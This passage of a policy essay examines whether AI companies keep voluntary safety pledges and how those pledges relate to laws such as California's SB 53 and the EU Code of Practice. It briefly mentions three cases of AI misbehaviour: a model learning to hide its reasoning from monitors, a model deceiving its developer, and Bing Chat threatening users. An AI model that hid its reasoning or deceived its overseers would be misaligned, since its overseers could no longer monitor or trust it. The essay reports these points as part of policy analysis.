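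Some companies have published accounts of how they kept the pledges, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with parts of those accounts. Meta said it had met the pledge on sharing information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers counted that as public reporting and gave credit for information sharing only where it went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but it got no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Both companies may have been sincere, but the pledges were vague enough for a company to choose a reading that it already satisfied.

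### The Seoul commitments

Companies made a more testable promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, officially recorded in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In the law firm Freshfields' summary, each company agreed to publish a safety framework before a further summit in France in early 2025, including the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable".

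The promise specified a document and a deadline, so outsiders could count how many companies kept it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that published a framework and six that did not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also reports that eight of the 20 signatories failed to keep the promise, including all three from China.

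Two of these companies, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no framework in mid-2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Mistral did not answer the Institute's survey, while Z.ai confirmed that it had not published a framework "yet". Asked separately about its plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, Z.ai replied that it had an internal plan but had not published it because the field was developing quickly and much remained uncertain. That is a weak reason for still having no published framework more than a year after the deadline, because Z.ai could have published a cautious one and revised it later, as other companies have done.

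The 12 frameworks are better evidence that a pledge can have an effect, although the Seoul summit did not prompt all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023. A public deadline could well have led companies that had no framework before the summit to publish one.

Publishing a framework also keeps only the part of the promise that is easiest to check. Signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Outsiders can check whether a company has kept that promise only if they know what the thresholds mean. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They concluded that the wording was often too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to determine "whether commitments have been kept". They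 acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

Companies also report different levels of progress in putting their frameworks into practice. In the 2026 survey, Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had implemented most of theirs, and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. The Future of Life Institute could not verify these answers. OpenAI may have interpreted the question more strictly than the others rather than done less work.

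### What the 2026 scorecard adds

For the summer 2026 edition of the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. No company did better than a C+. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where 4.0 is an A, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning earlier promises to pause.

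The grades are only a limited guide to whether companies keep their word. The experts judged safety practices against their own standards and chose how much weight to give each indicator, so a company could keep every promise it had made and still fail. The Institute also has strong views. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said when it released the results that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff," as quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The indicators include whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence and whether it answered the Institute's survey. The index takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, the organisation where Stelling and colleagues work, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

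The evidence behind the grades is useful even to readers who distrust the grades. For example, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The White House pledge covers outside testing for major public releases, so OpenAI could finish the tests after internal use began and still keep the pledge. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model, and whether OpenAI kept that promise depends on whether "deploying" includes use by a company's own staff. That definition matters more as companies rely on unreleased models for their research.

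OpenAI also answered that it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside authority if tests showed that a model was too dangerous to release. Google DeepMind pointed to a clause in its framework under which it "aims" to share relevant information with governments where appropriate. Both companies had signed the 2023 pledge to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments. Their answers are not evidence that they broke it, but three years later neither company had made such sharing a firm rule for models found too dangerous to release.

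### When safety and ethics teams change products

A pledge can affect a product only if somebody inside the company has the power to act on it. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Half of them worked for social media companies and half for companies that sell mainly to businesses. The interviews ran from February to July 2023, before any frontier developer had published a safety framework.

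The interviewees had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. One had helped build a fairness measure into the system a company used to compare product versions. "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another," this person said. Another joined work on a major product three months before its launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

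Ethics teams were most likely to succeed when the law supported them. One interviewee said that one lawyer who called a change a legal requirement could overrule any number of unhappy executives. Teams also succeeded when they could present an ethical problem as a product fault, such as a chatbot that made things up and put customers off. Crises temporarily gave them unusual power, sometimes with lasting effects. One engineer's emergency measure for handling sensitive content during unrest became a permanent project.

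Without one of these advantages, they had little to bargain with. If a fairness problem carried no legal risk and fixing it would hurt the product, one manager said, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today." In another case, an ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive requests to a new generative AI product. The product team saw the feature as a selling point and kept it, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere.

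A voluntary pledge lacks the legal force that helped ethics teams most. The pledge might still help if the company turns it into a compulsory review before each launch, because such reviews gave ethics staff more bargaining power. Even then, product teams usually had the final say. One employee whose findings would not matter worked at a company with clear ethics guidelines and a formal release process.

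The interviewees were describing their own influence, and Ahlawat and colleagues did not interview the product teams. The interviewees might have overlooked changes that product teams made because they anticipated objections. Still, the study is a reason to treat the existence of a safety team as weak evidence, and it supports Wang and colleagues' decision to also look for resources or authority.

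OpenAI's 2026 survey answers include a more recent case in which a company's commitment did affect its work. OpenAI had publicly committed to keeping its models' written reasoning as easy to monitor as possible, and had urged developers not to reward or penalise that reasoning in training, since a model might learn to hide what it was doing. In May 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised the reasoning of some already released models to a limited extent. It corrected the training process and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor.

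This is OpenAI's own account, and the company had a practical reason to fix the mistake, because it uses its models' reasoning to study them. But it had set itself a specific standard, found it had fallen short, and reported the failure publicly. That would have been harder with a promise as vague as "advancing AI safety research".

### Measuring the effect of a pledge

To find out whether a pledge changed anything, researchers need scores from before and after companies signed it, and the same scores for similar companies that did not sign. They can then calculate:

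effect = (signatories after − signatories before) − (non-signatories after − non-signatories before)

Suppose that signatories improve from 40% to 60%, while similar non-signatories improve from 35% to 50%. The estimated effect of the pledge is 5 percentage points, which is the signatories' 20-point gain minus the 15 points the others gained without signing. This estimate is right only if both groups would have improved equally without the pledge, which is doubtful if the companies that sign are those already planning to do more.

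Wang and colleagues measured only one of these four numbers, the signatories' score afterwards. Researchers could estimate the others by applying the same 30 indicators to documents from before July 2023 and to developers that never signed. Apple would be a good first case because it signed a year after the first group, so researchers could compare its practices in early 2024 with those of companies that had already signed. Apple scored 13% five months after signing, which suggests that the pledge had not yet led it to disclose much.

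Among Chinese developers, Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not. By mid-2026, none of the three had published a framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also had almost identical overall scores in the index, 0.88 and 0.87, even though the experts gave some credit simply for signing safety commitments. Signing made no visible difference here, though two companies are far too few to settle the matter. The five American developers in the index all signed, so they cannot be compared in this way.

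Repeated scorecards could provide the before-and-after comparison. The summer 2026 index kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced in December 2025. Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because it published a more detailed framework. But the Future of Life Institute notes that Meta and other companies expanded their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The best period for measuring the effect of pledges without legal pressure is therefore probably before August 2025, when the European Union's obligations for general-purpose AI models took effect.

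## Whether pledges replace law or prepare the way for it

Companies' promises may forestall a law by satisfying the people pressing for it, or they may encourage one by showing that a practice works and supplying wording for the rule. Industries have often been open about wanting to forestall laws. A technical director of the American appliance makers' association argued that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government". In 1995 six large Wall Street firms agreed to tighten their controls on derivatives sales, hoping to head off legal limits. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) quote both examples in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, then model when forestalling a law benefits an industry and whether it harms the public. The Journal of Law and Economics published the final version in 2000.

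### When a promise stops a campaign

A simplified version of their model needs only four quantities. A public group wants a rule of strength r, and industry already does s of its own accord. If the group campaigns, it wins with probability p, and the campaign costs it F whether it wins or loses. Victory would only raise the standard from s to r, so the group campaigns if

p(r − s) > F

Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of strength is worth 1 to the public and costs industry 1, and that r = 10, p = 0.6 and F = 3. If industry does nothing, the group campaigns, because it expects to gain 6 at a cost of 3. If industry offers s = 5, the group does not campaign, because the expected further gain of 0.6 × 5 = 3 no longer exceeds the cost. Industry then pays 5 instead of an expected 6, and the public gets 5 instead of an expected 6 − 3 = 3. Both sides are better off because the group no longer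 has to pay for a campaign that it might lose.

The smallest offer that stops a campaign is r − F/p, so the result depends heavily on how expensive it is to campaign:

| Cost of campaigning (F) | Smallest offer that works | What industry does | What the public gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7 | Offers nothing and fights, at an expected cost of 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | Offers 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.7 | Offers 1.7 | 1.7 |
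| 6 or more | 0 | Nothing, because no campaign is coming | 0 |

The public does better when campaigning costs 3 than when it costs 2, because industry would have to offer so much to prevent a very cheap campaign that it would rather fight. Maxwell and colleagues found the same possibility in their full model, and warned that governments that pay for consumer groups to intervene in regulation could end up hurting consumers. For an obscure and technical subject, the more realistic worry is probably the bottom rows of the table, where people cannot afford to organise and get weak promises or none.

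The full model has three stages. Companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to enter politics, and if they do, both sides lobby. Finally, the companies compete in the market. Voluntary cuts make consumers less eager to lobby and companies more determined to resist, since each further cut is worth less to consumers and costs companies more. But if both sides still lobby, total cuts are higher than they would have been without the voluntary ones, provided that one side's lobbying does not greatly change how well the other side's works. Under that condition, consumers are never worse off when voluntary cuts keep them out of politics.

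The comparison is with the political fight they would otherwise have had, which is a low standard. In the same model, that fight produces weaker rules than would be best for society, partly because consumers are numerous and each is tempted to leave the lobbying to others. Voluntary action can move standards even further from the ideal.

Maxwell and colleagues assume that voluntary action is binding. Their examples are a cleaner process built into a factory and a contract that gives an environmental group the right to dictate how a company logs a forest. A frontier developer's safety framework is much easier to undo. Anthropic, for example, replaced its commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

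In the example with F = 3, suppose that industry promises 5 and delivers half. The public gets 2.5, less than the 3 it could have expected from campaigning. Industry has to deliver at least 60% of the promise for the public to do as well as it would by campaigning. The public loses out because the shortfall is discovered too late. A group that learned of it in time could still campaign, and the public could then expect 2.5 + (0.6 × 7.5) − 3 = 4.

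Later work adds qualifications. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that self-regulation by companies may bring smaller gains than government regulation, and that those gains depend on a genuine effort rather than "greenwashing". *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models the contest over time and finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. Delay is harmful when the thing being regulated changes within months, as frontier models do.

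### What voluntary action did in other industries

Pledges can forestall law only if they reduce the demand for it. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* with experiments on three groups that ask for environmental rules: voters, activists reached with help from the conservation group Audubon, and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

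These experiments are good evidence on the first step of forestalling, because the researchers controlled what people learned about the programmes. But the experiments measured what people wanted from government, not what legislatures later did, and all the issues were environmental. If the result applies to AI, joint pledges such as those at the White House and in Seoul should reduce demand for law more than one company's framework does, and a prominent company that does not join should weaken the effect for everyone.

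Maxwell and colleagues tested whether the threat of law makes companies do more, using data on 17 toxic chemicals whose release no regulation limited. US emissions of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. The economists measured the threat of regulation in each state by per-capita membership in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Since pollution might itself affect who joins, they first predicted membership from education, voting and other state characteristics. States with higher predicted membership had lower toxic releases per dollar of goods shipped.

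The result fits the theory, but educated states that vote Democratic may have cleaner factories for reasons unrelated to any threat of regulation. The timing also gives the theory some support. A 1986 law made companies report their toxic releases, which in the model lowered the cost of campaigning. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to cut their emissions of the 17 chemicals voluntarily, with no penalty for failing. Emissions of these chemicals fell by 42% over the next three years, compared with 22% for the other chemicals that companies had to report. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that companies took the invitation as a sign that regulation might follow, though they accept that the programme's own effect is hard to measure.

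The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a closer match for AI safety frameworks. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade association, created it in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands and polls showed that the public blamed the whole industry. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets, assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

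King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a facility of its size in its branch of the industry. Companies with worse records than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. So were large companies and those with well-known names, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

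Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler statistical tests they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, that gap was no longer statistically significant, but this stricter test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. It is therefore safer to conclude that membership did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it down.

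King and Lenox could also compare members and non-members before and after the programme began, which Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House pledges do not allow. After 1990, members kept improving at their old pace while non-members improved faster than before, possibly because the programme drew public attention to them. If so, the programme did some good, but not among the companies it was meant to improve. The study covers only toxic emissions, and members may have improved in other ways, such as preparing for accidents. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

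King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power. Nuclear companies also set up their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but it had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which carried out its own inspections and once ordered a shutdown. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes discipline their members through outside pressure or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance. Responsible Care had no third-party certification before 2002.

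Different forms of outside pressure can have different effects. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to police themselves. Those facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through.

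This only appears to contradict the forestalling model, in which a threat makes companies do more. A company under threat may want the relief that a promise brings more than it wants to change its behaviour, and whether it keeps the promise then depends on inspections. Companies made the White House pledges under considerable political pressure, after what Schuett and colleagues describe as several congressional hearings and a White House meeting on AI. But the pledges came with almost nothing that corresponds to inspections. By Short and Toffel's findings, those are poor conditions for voluntary promises.

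### Voluntary commitments with sanctions

Some researchers argue that AI pledges could work better than general regulation if breaking them carried a penalty. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled two teams racing for a large prize. In each round, a team can work safely, which costs money, or cut corners, which is free and faster. If a team that cut corners wins, a disaster may destroy everything it has gained.

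In the model, cutting corners makes a team s times as fast, and the teams' choices depend on the probability of disaster. When that probability is above 1 − 1/(3s), both teams work safely, and when it is below 1 − 1/s, both cut corners. In both cases, their choice is also best for them collectively. Between these values, they would be better off if both were careful, but each does better by cutting corners. If s is 1.5, this middle range runs from a 33% to a 78% chance of disaster.

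Punishing all unsafe work would solve the problem in the middle zone but discourage worthwhile risks below it, and nobody knows in advance which zone a technology is in. So Han and colleagues let each team choose whether to commit to safe work. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and a team that then cheats is slowed down as punishment by the other team or an outside institution. A team that refuses to commit can cut corners without punishment. In computer simulations where many teams copied successful strategies, these arrangements produced socially beneficial outcomes across all zones of a short race.

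The penalties in the published examples are severe. A cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, which leaves it slower than a careful rival. The model also assumes that somebody notices the breach. A pledge without legal force or inspections carries no such penalty and gives no assurance that anyone will notice a breach, so the results support making promises enforceable rather than relying on pledges like those of 2023.

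A more serious gap for anyone worried about catastrophic risk is that, in the model, only the team that causes a disaster loses anything. "Over-regulation" here means discouraging gambles that pay off for the developers on average, including some with a one-in-four chance of disaster. If a disaster also harmed people outside the race, society would want caution under a wider range of conditions, and the case for leaving companies free to refuse would be weaker.

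### From safety framework to legal duty

The first American attempt to build on the pledges was an executive order that President Biden issued about three months after the first companies signed. It required reports on systems more advanced than any that existed at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then, binding rules for frontier developers have come mainly from two American states and the European Union.

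California's first attempt at a law, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), he objected that the bill dealt with risks nobody had yet observed, and called for practices "rooted in science and fact". A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

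SB 53 applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights, whether it uses outside assessors and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. Leading developers were already doing most of this voluntarily, and the statute made it mandatory.

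The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

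The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and secure those models, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in detail how to do so. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that refuse, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act by other means.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU Code of Practice and AI Act |
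|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Submit it to the EU's AI Office and follow it |
| Outside testing | Disclose whether it took place | Disclose whether it took place | Required by default, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
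| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million in Europe, but at most $1 million per violation in California. The California maximum is a twentieth of either of Anthropic's two $20 million gifts to Public First Action. For companies of this size, the California fine matters mainly because a finding that a developer broke its own safety promises would embarrass the developer and could help people suing it.

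Both states also added duties that had little to do with safety frameworks. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services and regularly send it summaries of the risks from internal use. The state also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, and bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about those dangers. Previously, a company that publicly overstated its safeguards risked mainly its reputation.

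Neither state sets a maximum level of risk or requires a company to pause. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company may therefore loosen a threshold just as a model approaches it, without anyone's approval.

### A template or a ceiling?

The text of SB 53 is unusually direct evidence that pledges prepared the way for law. The legislature notes in the bill's findings that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The pledges thus made legislating easier, because lawmakers could point to working examples when companies objected that a duty was impractical, and the gaps between companies gave them a reason to act. This does not fit the prediction that legislators would cite pledges as a reason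 to wait.

In Europe, the pledges had less effect on whether legislators passed a law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the first frontier safety framework, and legislators agreed on duties for general-purpose models while most developers still had no framework. Company practice influenced how the Code spelled out those duties.

Someone who suspects capture could accept all this and still argue that the pledges limited how far the laws went, because once leading companies' practice defines responsible behaviour, anything stricter looks extreme. The chemical industry offers a precedent. Maxwell and colleagues cite a report that Union Carbide had used its membership of Responsible Care as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices. The American AI statutes are largely consistent with this argument. On safety measures themselves, they require little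 that the leading companies had not already promised, and New York removed the provision that went furthest beyond company practice.

But SB 1047, which was also built around safety protocols that developers would write themselves, went well beyond what they had pledged, and the legislature still passed it. Newsom's stated objections concerned the evidence for the risks and the bill's focus on the largest models, not whether voluntary promises were adequate. New York's amendments came after intense lobbying, which could have weakened the bill even without the pledges. Both states do have a ceiling, but there is little evidence that the pledges caused it.

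The EU Code is the best evidence against the idea that company pledges set a general ceiling on later rules. Signatories must seek independent outside evaluation unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They must also decide whether a model's risks are acceptable and hold the model back if the risks are not, though they define much of the standard themselves. The Code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework three months before the Code appeared, so a text that simply copied company practice would probably have left manipulation out.

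A law that requires only what the leading companies already do can still change the behaviour of companies further behind. Meta and other companies expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which suggests that the prospect of a fine led them to do more than their promises had.

Making pledges legally binding also gives companies a reason to promise less. If a developer can be fined for breaking its framework, it is safer to include only what the law requires. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI followed with its own compliance document in May 2026. Separate documents may help regulators find what they need, but they also let a company keep its most ambitious commitments where a breach is less likely to be illegal. To know what binds a developer, readers therefore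 have to check which document a promise appears in.

An early dispute over SB 53 shows how much depends on the wording of a developer's safety framework. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cyber capability, and the group argued that OpenAI's own safety framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, that the wording was ambiguous, and that it was confident it had complied. The group cannot enforce the law itself, because only California's attorney general can sue under it, but before 2026 it could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a voluntary pledge.

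Schuett and colleagues anticipated this kind of difficulty. Broad principles adapt to a changing technology better than detailed rules, which companies may treat as boxes to tick, but principles give less certainty and cost more to enforce. Schuett and colleagues therefore paired their proposal with close oversight and an urgent effort to build regulators' expertise. California adopted the flexibility more fully than the oversight. Its Office of Emergency Services receives reports, but no state agency has to approve a framework or judge whether its thresholds are sensible. New York's law creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and that office could become more demanding as its staff learn.

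Disclosure may be the most important thing these laws add, because it makes later rules easier to win. Casper and colleagues argue that governments should first require companies to produce the evidence that further regulation would depend on. Otherwise companies can withhold evidence of harm while others cite its absence as a reason to wait, much as the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by calling for more research. The forestalling model supports the same conclusion. In its illustrative example, cutting the cost of a campaign from 5 to 3 raises the offer that industry must make from 1.7 to 5.

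How much the public learns depends on what companies must report. Casper and colleagues recall that Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in early 2023, and that the company fixed the problems without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. SB 53 would probably not have required one. It covers incidents that cause death or injury, or in which a model deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, but not those in which a chatbot alarms people without hurting anyone.

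## How testimony, lobbying and draft bills shape AI law

Companies do most of their work to shape a law before the legislature votes on it, in hearings, private meetings and drafts that pass between lobbyists and legislators' staff. Outsiders see only part of this. Researchers have studied it by asking policy experts what happens in private, collecting what journalists report, and reading what companies and others write to regulators.

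### Interviews, news stories and public comments

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

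Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. One example is arguing that regulation would let China win. Interviewees also counted the White House pledges and Anthropic's safety framework as agenda-setting, because both gave legislators a ready-made idea of what regulation should look like. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details, where they have more data than anyone who disagrees with them.

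Advocacy, which covers lobbying meetings, briefings and private dinners, came up in thirteen interviews. Academic capture, where companies influence research by supplying money and computing power, came up in ten. One researcher recalled asking a circle of people at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, whether they had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and finding that a large share had. Information management, usually the withholding of important facts, came up in nine interviews. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

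Most interviewees worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most did not believe industry had already captured US policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence companies had. Wei and colleagues advise against declaring AI policy captured while the debates continue.

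The counts reflect what a small group of informed people considered important, and the list they were shown may have prompted some of their answers. A mechanism that came up in 15 interviews is therefore not necessarily more powerful than one that came up in four. Only four interviewees considered donations important, and one more expected them to become so, but two years later AI companies and investors were spending heavily on the midterm elections.

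*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. The researchers found 249 cases that fitted one of their 27 patterns of corporate capture. The most common were narratives that present regulation as unnecessary or harmful to innovation, and breaches or contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

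A sample like this can show what forms influence takes and which of them reporters notice. It cannot show how common influence is, because the researchers chose articles about moments when companies and governments were arguing over rules. It also misses private meetings that no reporter heard about, while a much-repeated slogan can appear many times. An executive's warning that a rule will stifle innovation counts as a case even if nobody acts on it and no policy changes.

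Public comments leave a better record. American agencies usually have to invite comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing the final version. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They excluded mass campaigns, some other material, and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. They then used an AI model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

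For comments of equal length, universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law than businesses did. This counts against the theory that companies capture regulators by burying them in technical material, and Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone have that effect. The difference fits the complaint about information management better, since a company that benefits from knowing more than the regulator has no reason to put everything it knows on the public record.

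Citations are an imperfect measure of useful evidence, though. A comment describing a developer's own unpublished test results may cite nothing and still be more informative than one with 50 footnotes. Citations are also a poor guide to whose comments influence the final rules. Tran and colleagues describe earlier research that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also describe a study of 854 rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

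### Testimony compared with conduct

When a company asks for a rule at one time and opposes it at another, it may have changed its mind or it may be telling different audiences different things. Dates help to distinguish the two because they can show whether the company held both positions at once. A company that has changed its mind gives a reason and takes the new position with everyone.

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for a federal agency that would license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licences of developers that broke safety standards. A month later TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union in 2022 for lighter treatment under the AI Act. The company had argued that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not in itself a high-risk system, although people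 could put it to high-risk uses. Wei and colleagues observe that many companies support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

OpenAI's two positions were logically compatible. Altman wanted licences for models above a capability threshold that nobody had yet set, and GPT-3 might well have fallen below it. But OpenAI favoured a strict rule that had not yet been written, while lobbying to soften one that was close to becoming law and would have covered products it was already selling. A company's support for regulation in general is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to a specific bill.

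By May 2025 Altman appeared to have changed his mind about licensing. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a company could release a model would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. Licensing developers differs from approving each model, but both let the government stop a company in advance. Altman cited competition with China. OpenAI had made a similar argument two months earlier, when it asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. The new position suited both the company and the new administration.

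California's SB 1047 forced developers to take a position on an actual bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024, while Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it. OpenAI argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, responded that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was actually proposed. Altman had asked for a federal agency, so opposing a state bill did not contradict his testimony. But the federal argument looks weaker now because he later rejected federal approval too.

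Anthropic first asked for SB 1047 to be changed to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", according to a letter quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*. The state would hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, instead of prescribing precautions in advance. Anthropic argued that such catastrophes were still hypothetical and that nobody had settled on best practice. After the legislature amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

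Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. That reason is consistent with concern for the public, but also with a wish to raise rivals' costs, a motive that a former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues. In January 2026 Amodei still considered transparency laws "the right place to start" (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but in June Anthropic published a framework for federal legislation that went well beyond transparency (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*).

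A power to block deployments is a form of enforcement before harm, which Anthropic had resisted in 2024. Its shift is better explained as a change of mind than as a contradiction. The company had based its earlier view on the state of the evidence, which had changed a great deal by 2026, and it moved towards rules that would cost it more.

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk backed the call. But at a conference three days after the essay appeared, Altman objected that some companies seemed willing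 to slow down or act responsibly only if their rivals did too, according to 陈 (2026) in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, a Chinese commentary on Anthropic's lobbying.

Altman's objection applies to Anthropic's conditional promises to pause, but also to the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards when a rival moves first. Anthropic did act on part of the plan without waiting for anyone, admitting outside evaluators and, in November, delaying a training run. Those steps make Amodei's call more credible than testimony alone would.

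### Anthropic's draft federal bill

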